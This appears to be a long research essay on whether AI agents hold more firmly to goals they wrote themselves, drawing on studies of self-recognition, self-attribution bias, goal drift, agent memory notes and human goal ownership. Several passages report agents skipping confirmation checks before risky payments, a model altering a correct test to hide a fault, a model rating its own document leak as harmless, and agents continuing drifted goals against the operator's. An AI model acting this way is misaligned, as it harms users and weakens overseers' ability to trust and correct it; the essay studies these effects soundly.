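Bai and colleagues found even less recognition. They collected 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words, in equal numbers from ten models, and asked each model which of the ten had written each text. Accuracy was between 10% and 11%, compared with 10% for random guessing. The models attributed at least 94% of the texts to the GPT and Claude families, which had written 40% of them. On the simpler question of whether a text was their own, some models almost always answered no, while GLM-4.5 identified nearly half of the texts as its own.

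*skepticism about introspection in llms* points out that the yes-or-no test was unfair. Only one text in ten was a model's own, so a model could notice signs of its own style and still be right that another model was more likely to have written the text. That doesn't explain the poor results when the models had to choose from a list. Llama's task was also easier because telling an assistant's sentence from a person's is much easier than telling one assistant from nine others.

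Even a model's confident claim that it wrote a text may be weak evidence of who wrote it. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers found a direction in a small Llama model's internal activity. They could use this direction to make the model claim or deny having written whatever it was reading.

The refund note gives the agent very little evidence of who wrote it. It is eight words long, including a figure, and many assistants would write the same sentence. The note is also unlikely to reappear in the assistant's turn, where a model's uncertainty about its own text is lowest. It may instead appear as the contents of a file, surrounded by order records and customers' messages. G. and Lindsey did not test such mixtures, and the models they used were much less capable than the best available.

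In practice, the agent will probably rely on the folder's label to judge who wrote a note. If the harness describes the folder as notes the agent wrote earlier, the agent has grounds for believing that it wrote this one, but those grounds are closer to testimony than to memory. The agent is also unlikely to question who wrote the note unless prompted. When Wang and colleagues replaced assistant turns in ordinary conversations and asked models to continue, the models almost never remarked on the change.

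If someone at the shop opened the folder and changed 5% to 3%, the wording would still be in the agent's style and wouldn't reveal the edit. The agent would be unlikely to change the figure back, because it probably has no stable preference between the two like the one Opus 4.5 had about gardens. It would most likely read "I should keep refunds under 3% of orders" as its own resolution and start refusing more refunds.

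## Does a model hold more firmly to what it wrote itself?

An agent that can't tell who wrote its refund note might still hold to the limit more firmly if it wrote the note itself. The shop could check this with the earlier test, in which it raises the official limit to 8% but leaves the old figure in memory, in either the agent's words or the shop's. Several experiments resemble parts of this test, and in most of them models tend to favor what they appear to have already said or done.

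There are at least four possible reasons for this. The simplest is familiarity, since a model may favour its own text because it finds it easy to predict. Position could also matter, because a model may treat whatever stands in an assistant message as settled. Only the other two reasons, perceived choice and commitment, sound much like ownership. The agent might keep to the limit because it has read that it was free to choose it. Or, if it has spent the morning turning people away because of the limit, it might keep doing so to stay consistent.

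### Essays for and against Putin

When psychologists ask people to write an essay defending a view they oppose, many of the writers move towards that view, especially if they believe they chose to write the essay. People who wrote it on a boss's orders can attribute what they wrote to those orders, and they usually change their minds much less.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In their first study, it wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him, and 50 about the normal distribution as a control. The researchers then introduced an unrelated task and told GPT-4o to disregard the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. They asked it to rate Putin's leadership, effect on Russia, economic record and vision, each on a seven-point scale. It rated him higher after praising him and lower after criticising him.

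The second study, with 900 runs, varied whether GPT-4o was offered a choice of side. In half the runs, the researchers told it which side to argue. In the other half, they said it could "freely choose" but added that they already had plenty of essays for one side, so an essay for the other would be more useful. Experiments on people use the same method to get the required essay while letting the writer feel responsible for it.

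The researchers report the size of the effect as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread within a group:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

By convention, 0.8 counts as large. The averages below are on a standardised scale, where zero is the overall average.

| | Essay ordered | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating after an essay for Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
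| After the control essay | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| After an essay against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| d between the essays for and against | 3.23 | 4.18 |

The effect was so large (d = 3.23) that nearly every run that followed a favourable essay rated Putin above the average run that followed a hostile one. Lehr and colleagues point out that experiments on people never produce effects this large. But d depends on the spread of the ratings, and 150 runs of one model probably vary much less than 150 people do, so the comparison with people exaggerates the effect. A more informative result is that the gap between the two averages grew by about a third, from 1.76 to 2.32, when GPT-4o was told it could choose.

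Measured against the controls, choice increased the shift in ratings by nearly the same amount for favourable and hostile essays. Without that comparison, choice seems to matter mainly for the favourable essays, because it also slightly raised the ratings after the control essay. The unadjusted difference for the hostile essays was small, and on the numerical ratings alone it could have been chance. The researchers also considered whether GPT-4o wrote more persuasive essays when it thought it had chosen the side. They had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays for quality and for how positive they were about Putin, and adjusting for these scores hardly changed the result.

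The researchers conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human self, since a choice can only matter to an agent for whom it is "my" choice. Their design kept authorship constant, because in both conditions GPT-4o wrote the essay and the researchers decided, in practice, which side it took. The conditions differed only in whether GPT-4o was told that the choice was up to it. If the result holds for goals, telling a shop's agent that it chose the refund limit might make it hold to that limit more firmly, even if the shop had steered it to that choice.

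Most of the effect did not depend on choice, though. GPT-4o's ratings shifted substantially even when it was told what to write, which is unusual in people. Lehr and colleagues accept that part of the shift may be a "context window effect", in which a model that has just written a page of praise tends to keep the same tone.

### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, think the context window is enough to explain the results. They object to treating it as a rival hypothesis, because everything a model writes depends on its context. They argue that the results would support talk of a self only if the model distinguished text it wrote from text the user provided.

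The researchers repeated the first study three times. In some runs the model wrote the essay, and in others the essay arrived in the user's message. One repetition used the ordinary chat interface, another used the developer API, and the last put the whole exchange into a single block of text, labeled by author. In all three, the ratings followed the essay's slant regardless of who had written it.

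This undermines the first study as evidence about authorship. A team leader who pasted in a page of complaints about serial refunders might harden the agent's attitude just as a page the agent wrote itself would. But the effects in the two conditions may have differed in size, and Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the second study, which provides the evidence about choice. They do argue that arbitrary changes in a prompt's wording can alter a model's answers dramatically, and that nobody has shown "freely choose" to be more than such a change.

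In *Reply to Cummins et al.*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answer that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient, and that new data "invalidate" their critics' evidence. Data on who wrote the essay would still leave open whether perceived choice matters. A better control would mention freedom without giving the model any. For example, the researchers could tell GPT-4o to write the essay and remark that another assistant had freely chosen its own topic. If the ratings moved as far as they did in the choice condition, mentioning freedom would be enough to explain the effect. If they didn't, the case for perceived choice would be much stronger, at least for opinions that GPT-4o expresses a minute later. The test would not show whether choice affects a commitment that has to last until next week, such as a refund limit.

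### Rating its own work

Newer models show a related tendency, called self-attribution bias, to rate the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as their own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rate actions such as code changes and emails. In the baseline, the model saw the action in a user message in a new conversation. In other runs, the action appeared in the model's own previous turn, or the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

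In one test, models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The researchers then ran the software's tests to see which patches worked. They measured how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones with a score called AUROC:

AUROC = P(r₊ > r₋) + ½ P(r₊ = r₋)

Here r₊ is the rating of a randomly chosen working patch and r₋ the rating of a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. GPT-5 scored 0.99 on its own patches when it saw them in a new conversation, so it put about one pair in a hundred in the wrong order. The score fell to 0.92 when the patch was in GPT-5's previous turn and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in one reply, or about eight and eleven wrongly ordered pairs in a hundred. The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones.

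Some individual ratings changed far more. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

The words of the patch were the same in both places, so a model's preference for its own style can't explain the bias. Position doesn't fully explain it either. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the formats that presented them as its own, its score stayed at 0.99, and across pairs of models the bias was strongest when a model rated what it had actually produced. Telling the model that it had written the patch, while leaving the patch in the user's message, had little effect, usually moving average ratings by no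 more than half a point on the ten-point scale. The bias appeared without any statement in the prompts that the model had chosen freely, so it doesn't require perceived choice.

Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing an action works like a commitment, which then affects how the model judges it. That is plausible, but a subtler form of familiarity is also consistent with their results. A patch may be easier to predict in the conversation that led to it than in a new one, even though its words are identical. This idea fits G. and Lindsey's finding that a model is most certain when it reads its own text in the assistant's turn. Researchers could measure certainty and leniency in the same trials to see whether they rise together.

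The rule that the model must really have produced the action has an exception. In a set of computer-use scenarios with ready-made actions, such as responses to phishing emails, placing the action in the model's turn was enough to lower some risk ratings considerably.

For the shop, these results suggest that the self-written note may influence the agent less than its origin implies. The agent opens the note as a file labelled as its own work, and that label resembles the explicit statement of authorship that made little difference. A compaction summary is in a more influential position because the harness inserts it as an assistant message. If GPT-4o wrote that summary for GPT-5 to read, the agent could be lenient towards a goal in another model's words. However, Khullar and colleagues did not test compaction, and rating a decision leniently is different from sticking to it.

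### Sticking to an answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured how readily models change their answers. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city such as Ban Pa Sak. Gemma then received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and gave a final answer. The researchers left Gemma's first answer visible in some trials and replaced it with "xx" in others.

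Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When advice opposed its first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Without advice, it never changed an answer it could see. Seeing the answer also raised the probability Gemma assigned to it by 0.21, although rereading a guess provides no new evidence about where a city is.

In a simpler task, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own answers, so it was still using the question and not just copying the earlier answer. But the planted answers were always wrong, so this control can't show whether Gemma sticks to an answer because it gave it or would accept any plausible answer in that position.

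The same experiments show that Gemma also overreacted to opposing advice. When its first answer was hidden, it reacted about 2.6 times as strongly as it should have, given the stated accuracy. When the answer was visible, the ratio was still 2.0 after the researchers adjusted for the boost from seeing it. An agent might therefore be reluctant to abandon its refund limit on its own, yet give in too easily when the team leader complains.

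### Taking over another model's history

On a longer task, an agent's context fills up with its own actions, so it has more past behaviour to stay committed to. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent to minimise emissions but to pursue profit for a while first. The longer most agents had pursued profit, the worse they were at returning to the original goal of minimising emissions. This trend disappeared when the researchers emptied the context but left the investments unchanged, so the difficulty came from the history in the context and not from the state of the fund.

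But when the researchers replaced the agents' earlier responses with random strings, drift still increased with the number of strings. Commitment to an earlier goal cannot explain this, because random strings contain no goal. The agents seem partly to have continued whatever pattern they found in their own turns, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

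Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave newer models the same job with profit as the goal, while messages from stakeholders pressed them to favour the environment. They measured drift at each step t as

GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B_system − B_misaligned) / B_total

where B_system is the money in investments that serve the goal in the system prompt, B_misaligned the money in investments that work against it, and B_total the whole budget. If 70% is in profitable companies and 30% in green ones, drift is 0.3. The newer models stayed at or near zero for 30 steps.

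The researchers then took a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps and had each newer model continue it for another ten, as though the history were its own. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

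A model from a different company, not Qwen or Gemini, had chosen those investments and written the messages that justified them. The familiarity of their own text is therefore an unlikely explanation, and they had made no real commitment to honour. Presenting the earlier actions as theirs in the context was enough to produce the effect. The effect also depends on the task. When the agents instead had to order the queue in an emergency room, only Qwen showed notable drift after taking over from GPT-4o mini under the same kind of pressure.

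Another of their experiments resembles the shop's change from 5% to 8%. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change. Qwen and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. The pressure in the second phase favoured profit, which may partly explain why some models kept the old goal.

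Menon and colleagues had expected models to be more susceptible to their own messages, because earlier research suggested that models recognise and favour what they wrote. Gemini 2.5 Flash doesn't fit that expectation well. It adopted GPT-4o mini's drift but readily abandoned its own course of action when the system prompt changed. The two experiments differ too much to settle the question. A fair comparison would give Gemini two equally long histories in which a model pursued the same goal, one written by Gemini and one by another model.

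Qwen's case would be a strange example of goal ownership, because Qwen held on to a goal that the operator had written and then withdrawn. After that, the goal remained only in the record of Qwen's earlier actions on it.

### The same request as a transcript and as a note

The experiments closest to the refund note are in *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, November 2026). Agents did small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, while a user told them to stop asking for confirmation. The agents then wrote notes about the session. In a new session, the harness loaded either the agent's note or the raw transcript, and the agent faced a task with much higher stakes, such as a large payment to an unverified account.

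Without any memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With the transcript, they skipped it in 10% to 60% of episodes, depending on the model and the kind of task. With their own notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of episodes and Opus in 35% to 58%. The notes increased skipping more than the transcript did in all eight comparisons.

The difference was even greater in another experiment, where agents had learned to update outdated software tests and then encountered a correct test that had caught a real fault. Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test to hide the fault in 82.3% of episodes when it had its own notes, 0.8% when it had transcripts, and 3.2% when it had no memory.

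The notes also differed from the transcripts in content, so this does not necessarily show that agents hold more firmly to their own words. Model judges rated 93% of 599 notes as giving broader permission than the user had. When a user asked an agent to "prioritize speed here", 77% to 99% of the notes, depending on the model, turned the request into a standing goal, and only 32 of 575 tied it to the task at hand. Equally broad notes written by a person might have had the same effect. However, the breadth of a note did not consistently predict how often agents acted unsafely, so it may not be the full explanation. The transcripts also contained the agent's own messages, so both forms of memory were partly its own work.

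One of Sonnet 4.6's notes includes the words "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", which describe what the user wants. An agent that skips a check because of that note is trying to serve the user, however badly. The model worded the wish more broadly than the user did, but that does not make the wish the agent's own.

Writing something down doesn't guarantee that it will affect later behaviour. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a user made a passing remark, for example about anxiety, and then five models wrote memories of the chat. Between 78% and 100% of the notes recorded the remark. The study tested whether the models later omitted important information from their answers more often than after the same chat without the remark. The increase was clear only for DeepSeek, at 8 percentage points. For Gemini, most of the increase appeared even when the chat had not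 included the remark.

### A comparison nobody has made

None of these experiments compares how firmly an agent holds to the same standing goal, in identical words, when it appears in the system prompt, a user's memory entry or a note the agent wrote itself. Chen moved the same company policies between channels, but to measure what compaction loses. Liang and colleagues compared notes with transcripts, and in their main experiments each model read only notes it had written itself.

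To make the comparison, the shop could keep the sentence "Keep refunds under 5% of orders" the same and change one other thing at a time. It would then raise the official limit to 8% and see which version of the agent was slowest to adopt the new limit.

| If the agent keeps to 5% because of | It should become less firm when the shop |
|---|---|
| Familiarity | has another model reword the limit without changing its meaning |
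| Position | moves the same text from an assistant message to a file |
| Perceived choice | describes the limit as an order instead of the agent's decision |
| Commitment | removes the record of refunds the agent has already refused |

Authority would complicate the results, because the agent has good reason to give the system prompt more weight than its own notes. It might follow the shop's sentence more firmly than its own because it respects the chain of command, even if it had thought of the limit first. The shop would learn more by comparing notes with the same authority, for instance by swapping the notes of two agents that run on different models.

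### Firmness and ownership

If the shop ran the experiment and found that the agent did hold more firmly to its own note, that firmness alone would not make the limit the agent's own on most philosophical accounts. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, for example, has a very firm craving that he wants to be rid of.

Another problem is that the bias seems to have little to do with what the agent values, since the same action can look dangerous in one message and harmless in another. GPT-5 became worse at telling its good patches from its bad ones when the patches appeared in its own turn. If it had any stake in writing correct code, the bias worked against that stake. Similarly, an agent that judged 5% to be fair to customers would have reason to want an unbiased view of whether its refusals had been fair.

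An interpretationist could reply that if authorship really changes which goal the agent defends, the cause of that change doesn't matter. Human attachments often have undignified origins too. Someone may join a choir because a friend nagged them, tell everyone it was their own idea, and end up loving it. The need to seem consistent may have started the attachment, but after ten years of rehearsals it would be odd to deny that the love of singing is theirs.

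The choir example is convincing because the singer's attachment spread. The singer practises at home, recommends the choir to colleagues, and would look for another one after moving to a new town. The firmness in these experiments is much more local, varying between models, between an investment fund and an emergency room, and sometimes between two versions of one model. The interpretationist would have a better case if the agent carried the limit into new sessions, argued for it when the figures changed, and made exceptions for good reasons.

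As a version of Christman's test for alienation, the shop could also tell the agent that it seems to defend the 5% limit only because the software put the figure in one of its earlier turns. If the agent then drops the limit, it may have had no other reason to keep it. But models tend to overreact to criticism, as Gemma did, so the shop should try the same explanation on something the agent has plenty of reason to keep, such as telling customers the truth. If the agent gives that up too, the test shows only how easily it backs down.

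## Are people more committed to goals they write themselves?

Experiments on models have only approached this question indirectly, but psychologists can test it directly in people. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) had a language model write personal goals for some people while others wrote their own. They measured psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine". It helps to call this felt ownership, because people can have the feeling about a goal that isn't theirs on any philosophical account, and can lack it about a goal that is theirs.

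### Goals for the new year

In early 2026 Chi and colleagues recruited 470 American adults who had not yet made New Year's resolutions. Everyone first wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including what had felt rewarding and what had been frustrating. One group then wrote three goals of 30 to 50 words each. The other group received three goals that GPT-5.2 had drawn from their reflections, and had to retype them word for word so that both groups did a similar amount of typing.

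The writers and GPT-5.2 both had instructions to make their goals "SMART" (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each goal from 1 to 5 on these criteria, and its scores closely matched those of human raters on a sample of 90. Participants rated everything else from 1 to 7. A positive d means the self-written goals scored higher.

| | Wrote their own goals | GPT-5.2 wrote them | d |
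|---|---|---|---|
| SMART quality | 3.70 | 4.69 | −2.26 |
| Felt ownership | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| "Reflects what I truly want" | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Feeling capable of it | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| Difficulty | 4.66 | 4.09 | 0.41 |
| Clarity | 6.07 | 6.18 | −0.15 |

GPT-5.2 wrote better goals than people did by the usual checklist, but people cared much less about them. When 332 participants came back two weeks later, 72.8% of those who had written their own goals said they had acted on at least two of the three, compared with 46.6% of those given GPT-5.2's goals. People who had written their own goals also remembered them more accurately, even though GPT-5.2's contained more numbers and deadlines that could have helped people remember them.

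GPT-5.2 wrote all its goals in the first person, as if the participant were the author. The shop agent's note, "I should keep refunds under 5% of orders", is also in the first person. In the experiment, GPT-5.2's goals felt less like the participants' own than goals they had written, despite the first-person wording and even when they typed out every word.

### Does felt ownership explain the difference?

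Chi and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect on commitment ran through felt ownership. It splits the total effect of authorship, c, into two parts:

c = ab + c′

Here a is the effect of authorship on felt ownership, b is the difference in commitment associated with each extra point of felt ownership, and c′ is the part of the commitment gap that felt ownership doesn't account for. The total gap in commitment was 1.52 points. For someone with average confidence in their own abilities, felt ownership accounted for about 1.29 of those points, or roughly 85%. The figure was larger for less confident people and smaller for more confident ones. Across commitment, importance and feeling capable, the share ranged from 84% to 108%. Where it exceeded 100%, the remainder slightly favoured GPT-5.2's goals. SMART quality explained none of these gaps.

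Those percentages probably overstate the effect of felt ownership. Participants answered all the questions in one sitting, and "I feel like these are *my* goals" is similar to "I feel that this goal reflects what I truly want". If the two items partly measure the same attitude, one will seem to explain the other almost completely. The causation could also be reversed, since people may disown a goal because they don't want it.

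The result for action avoids the first problem, because participants rated their felt ownership two weeks before they reported what they had done. Felt ownership accounted for 32% of the effect on action, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero. A third factor could have raised both felt ownership and action, although Chi and colleagues consider the causal direction unambiguous. For example, someone who writes "Walk the dog before work every day" may already have a dog and boots and intend to go.

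The experiment also can't separate the effect of choosing a goal from the effect of wording it, because the writers did both and the other group did neither. GPT-5.2 might have read a complaint about tiredness and proposed a fitness plan to somebody who wanted a new job. A third group that chose their own goals but left the wording to GPT-5.2 could have helped separate the two effects. If they had felt nearly as much ownership as the writers, the choice of goal would matter more than the wording. Chi and colleagues cite earlier research on AI ghostwriting in which the loss of felt ownership was much smaller, at about d = 0.21. That is consistent with choice mattering more, but the tasks were too different to settle it.

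### Three routes to the feeling

These measurements are based on a theory by the management researchers Jon Pierce, Tatiana Kostova and Kurt Dirks, who proposed that people come to feel something is theirs by investing themselves in it, getting to know it closely, and controlling it. Writing a goal involves all three, because the writer puts thought into it, knows why they chose it over others, and decides what it says.

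Putting effort into something can make people value it more or feel more ownership of it, even when the result is mediocre. In research on the "IKEA effect", people valued things more when they had assembled them themselves. Chi and colleagues cite work by Nikhita Joshi and Daniel Vogel in which people felt more ownership of AI-assisted writing when they had given the model longer prompts.

Chi and colleagues say that having a model write one's goals involves none of the three routes. That seems too strong for their own experiment, since the goals were based on reflections the participants had supplied. Asked to rate from 0 to 100 how far they had authored the goals, the GPT-5.2 group averaged 36, with wide variation. People who wrote nothing can also follow these routes. A nurse who takes over a ward's hand-washing target can learn why the hospital set it and be allowed to decide how to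 meet it, and may come to feel quite possessive about it.

### Being told why

In the 1980s Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had conflicting results about assigned goals. Latham had found that people did about as well with an assigned goal as with one they had helped set, while Erez had found that they did worse. They designed a series of experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator, and published the results in 1988. Much of the disagreement came from how the experimenters had assigned the goals. Latham's had explained the reasons for the goal, whereas Erez's had just told people what to do. People could be as committed to an assigned goal as to one they had helped set if they were given reasons for it, but not if they were given only a curt instruction.

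This doesn't contradict the New Year experiment. Latham and Erez mainly studied short tasks chosen by the experimenter, and people may be less willing to accept a stranger's goals for their own year. GPT-5.2 also gave no reasons for its choices, so its goals were closer to Erez's curt instructions. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with a short explanation of why each goal suited the participant. Chi and colleagues suggest that classical goal-setting theory implicitly assumed self-set goals, but that is hard to reconcile with a well-known dispute about assigned goals.

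Self-determination theory (Deci and Ryan, 2000) offers an explanation of why reasons help. It describes four ways an outside demand can govern someone's behaviour. Suppose the shop also has a human assistant with the same refund limit. Under external regulation, the assistant keeps to 5% to avoid a telling-off. Under introjected regulation, the assistant would feel guilty about exceeding the limit but sees no point in it. With identification, the assistant accepts that the shop needs a limit to stay in business. With integration, the limit also fits the assistant's other values, such as treating customers fairly.

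The assistant wrote none of this, yet Deci and Ryan would say the limit becomes more the assistant's own at each step. They describe an introjected rule as "within the person, but still relatively external to the self". Similarly, a goal can be in an agent's memory folder and still be relatively external to the agent.

A 1994 experiment by Deci and colleagues tested three things that might help people internalise a demand. Participants did a dull task, and the researchers varied whether they gave a reason for it, acknowledged that it was boring, and emphasised choice over control. Participants were then free to continue or do something else. Each of the three increased how much they chose to continue and how much they said they valued the task.

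When at least two of the three were present, the people who did more also tended to enjoy the task and feel free. When only one or none was present, the people who did more enjoyed it less and felt less free. An observer who measured only persistence would have counted both groups as committed.

Commitment can also vary when authorship stays the same. Deci and Ryan cite a study of New Year's resolutions in which students were more likely to have kept a resolution two months later if their reasons for making it were more autonomous. The students had presumably made all the resolutions themselves.

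### Goals that fit

Sheldon and Elliot (1999), in *Goal Striving, Need Satisfaction, and Longitudinal Well-Being*, call a goal self-concordant when it is consistent with a person's developing interests and core values. In their model, people put more sustained effort into such goals, so they are more likely to achieve them, and they benefit more when they do. The model fitted three longitudinal data sets, including one from 169 American students followed for three months.

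More recently, *Goal motives, goal-regulatory processes, psychological needs, and well-being* (Sezer, Riddell and colleagues, 2024) combined 77 studies and found support for the model's main claim, with correlations above 0.40 between its parts. These are associations, so some of the pattern may arise because doing well in general makes people feel good about their goals.

Self-concordance is closer than felt ownership to the philosophical accounts based on values or coherence, because it concerns how a goal fits the rest of the person. A model could in principle write a highly self-concordant goal for someone. Suppose a woman has wanted for years to make peace with her sister, and GPT-5.2 proposes "I will call my sister for 20 minutes every Sunday through March." The goal may suit her perfectly and still sound too corporate to feel like her own. Low felt ownership in the New Year experiment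 could therefore mean that some participants didn't want the goal and others would just have worded it differently.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

People can also make the opposite mistake of treating something as theirs when it isn't. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

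Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers counted every later sign of detection. They usually gave reasons for the choice they had not made, and independent raters found these as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons for genuine choices. Some cited a feature that only the substituted face had. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

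People can also fail to notice changes to opinions that matter more than a stranger's face. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick questionnaire that reversed some of people's answers to moral questions. When participants then discussed their answers, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said.

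But some participants may have noticed the swaps and kept quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on a computer with 64 people while measuring their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not the participant mentioned them, and participants admitted afterwards to noticing some swaps they had not reported. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people are hesitant to speak up rather than blind to their choices. Such hesitation probably accounts for part of the original effect. Wider pupils are weaker evidence that people noticed the other swaps, because the body may react to something odd that the person never consciously identifies.

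People may not keep a preference that was falsely attributed to them. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate how sympathetic faces looked, then altered some of the ratings by three points on a ten-point scale. Participants missed about 41% of the changes. After learning that some ratings had been altered, they gave the false rating as their original one in only 3% of trials. Claude Opus 4.5 similarly explained an inserted preference for lawns as its own, then chose wildflowers.

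None of these experiments measured felt ownership on a scale, and choosing a face is not the same as adopting a goal. But they show that someone can sincerely explain a choice as their own when they never made it. A person who felt ownership because of such a belief would be mistaken about who made the choice, but might still go on to adopt it.

### The three routes when a model writes a note

Of the three routes, investment is the least convincing for the shop's agent when it writes its refund note. Effort matters to people partly because their time and energy are scarce. Writing the note takes up a few tokens of the agent's context window, but it doesn't leave the agent more tired or short of time. The nearest counterpart is the tendency of models to judge an action more leniently after producing it. That tendency largely disappeared when they saw the same action in a new conversation,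 and the agent will also read its note in a new conversation.

While it is writing, the agent does have a kind of close knowledge, because the difficult cases that prompted the note are still in its context. People keep some of that knowledge, as the writers in the New Year experiment did when they remembered their goals two weeks later. The agent keeps only what it saves. A longer note could explain why the limit mattered and describe the kettle that caused the trouble, but any model that opened the file would then have as much information about the goal as the author, so writing the note would give the author no lasting advantage.

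Control has the clearest counterpart, since the agent can usually edit its note but not the system prompt. But the team leader may be able to edit the note too, so control doesn't reliably follow authorship. Controlling the note also doesn't give the agent control over the goal, because the shop's limit would still be in the system prompt if the agent deleted its note.

These correspond to what causes a feeling in people, but they don't establish that a model has that feeling. The shop could give its agent Pierce's questionnaire, but a high score would be hard to interpret because a short course of training can change a model's self-reports. Even a person's sincere 7 out of 7 wouldn't show whether somebody had swapped the cards or whether the goal fits the person's values.

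## Can putting a goal into one's own words make it one's own?

People who write their own goals tend to feel that the goals are theirs. Some philosophers think that putting a motive into words can also change the motive or settle what it is. If they are right, finding words for one's own aim is quite different from finding words for someone else's, as a secretary does for a board.

### Finding the words for a motive

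Charles Taylor thinks that a person's motives depend partly on how that person understands them. In "Interpretation and the Sciences of Man" (1971), he calls a human being a "self-interpreting animal", whose interpretation of an experience helps make up what the experience means. Two later essays, "What Is Human Agency?" and "Self-Interpreting Animals", apply the idea to motives.

Taylor gives the example of a man trying to lose weight. At first he sees this as a question of dignity, and despises himself when he can't resist a cream cake. Then somebody persuades him to treat it as a calculation, in which eating less cake now brings more satisfaction later. He may go on refusing the same cakes, but his struggle is different, because he now sees giving in as a poor trade-off rather than as degrading.

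The man's first attitude involves strong evaluation, which Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, treats as Taylor's central concept. People evaluate strongly when they rank their desires by worth, for instance as noble or base, and not just by how much they want each thing. Taylor argues that a motive of this kind is often confused until the person finds words for it. Articulating the motive partly determines what it is, because the words give it a more definite shape, which then affects what the person feels and does. But Taylor also thinks people can describe their motives in ways that distort them.

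Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, agrees that something real happens in such cases, but denies that describing causes it, since anyone can describe anything as an exercise. If the man wrote "This is degrading" on the fridge without believing it, he would want the cake as much as before. Only a change in belief can change the motive, and he could come to believe it by reading a leaflet. Even then, one could say that a new motive has replaced the old one, just as someone who realises that their guilt is baseless may start to feel relieved, although they really did feel guilty before.

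A defender of Taylor can answer that finding the words and forming the belief often happen together. Someone who has never thought of eating in terms of dignity has no definite belief about it to put into words. Moran's own work suggests another reply. Suppose two people are grateful to the same benefactor, but one of them suspects that all gratitude conceals resentment. They will treat the benefactor differently, even if the suspicion is wrong. How a person interprets their gratitude is part of their attitude to the benefactor, so an accurate description of that attitude has to include the interpretation.

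These replies are better evidence that self-interpretation matters than that authorship does. The man took the idea of a calculation from somebody else, and it still changed his motive. The shop's agent might treat a hesitant customer with a broken kettle quite differently if it understood the 5% limit as a warning against dishonest customers rather than as a way to keep the shop in business. But the shop could give the agent either understanding. The agent's own note, "I should keep refunds under 5% of orders", barely interprets the limit.

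### Making up one's mind

Moran has a different account of what expression can do, based on two ways of answering a question about oneself. "What was I about to do?" is what Moran calls a theoretical question, because the person asking is trying to discover an intention they already had. "What am I going to do now?" is usually a deliberative question, because the person is trying to decide. They answer it by weighing the options, and the answer commits them to one.

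Beliefs work in a similar way. When people are asked whether they believe it will rain, they normally look at the sky, not at their own past behaviour. Moran calls this transparency, because they answer a question about their mind by answering one about the world. An answer reached this way is an avowal. A report instead treats the attitude as a fact about the speaker, which the speaker could have learned from evidence, as other people do.

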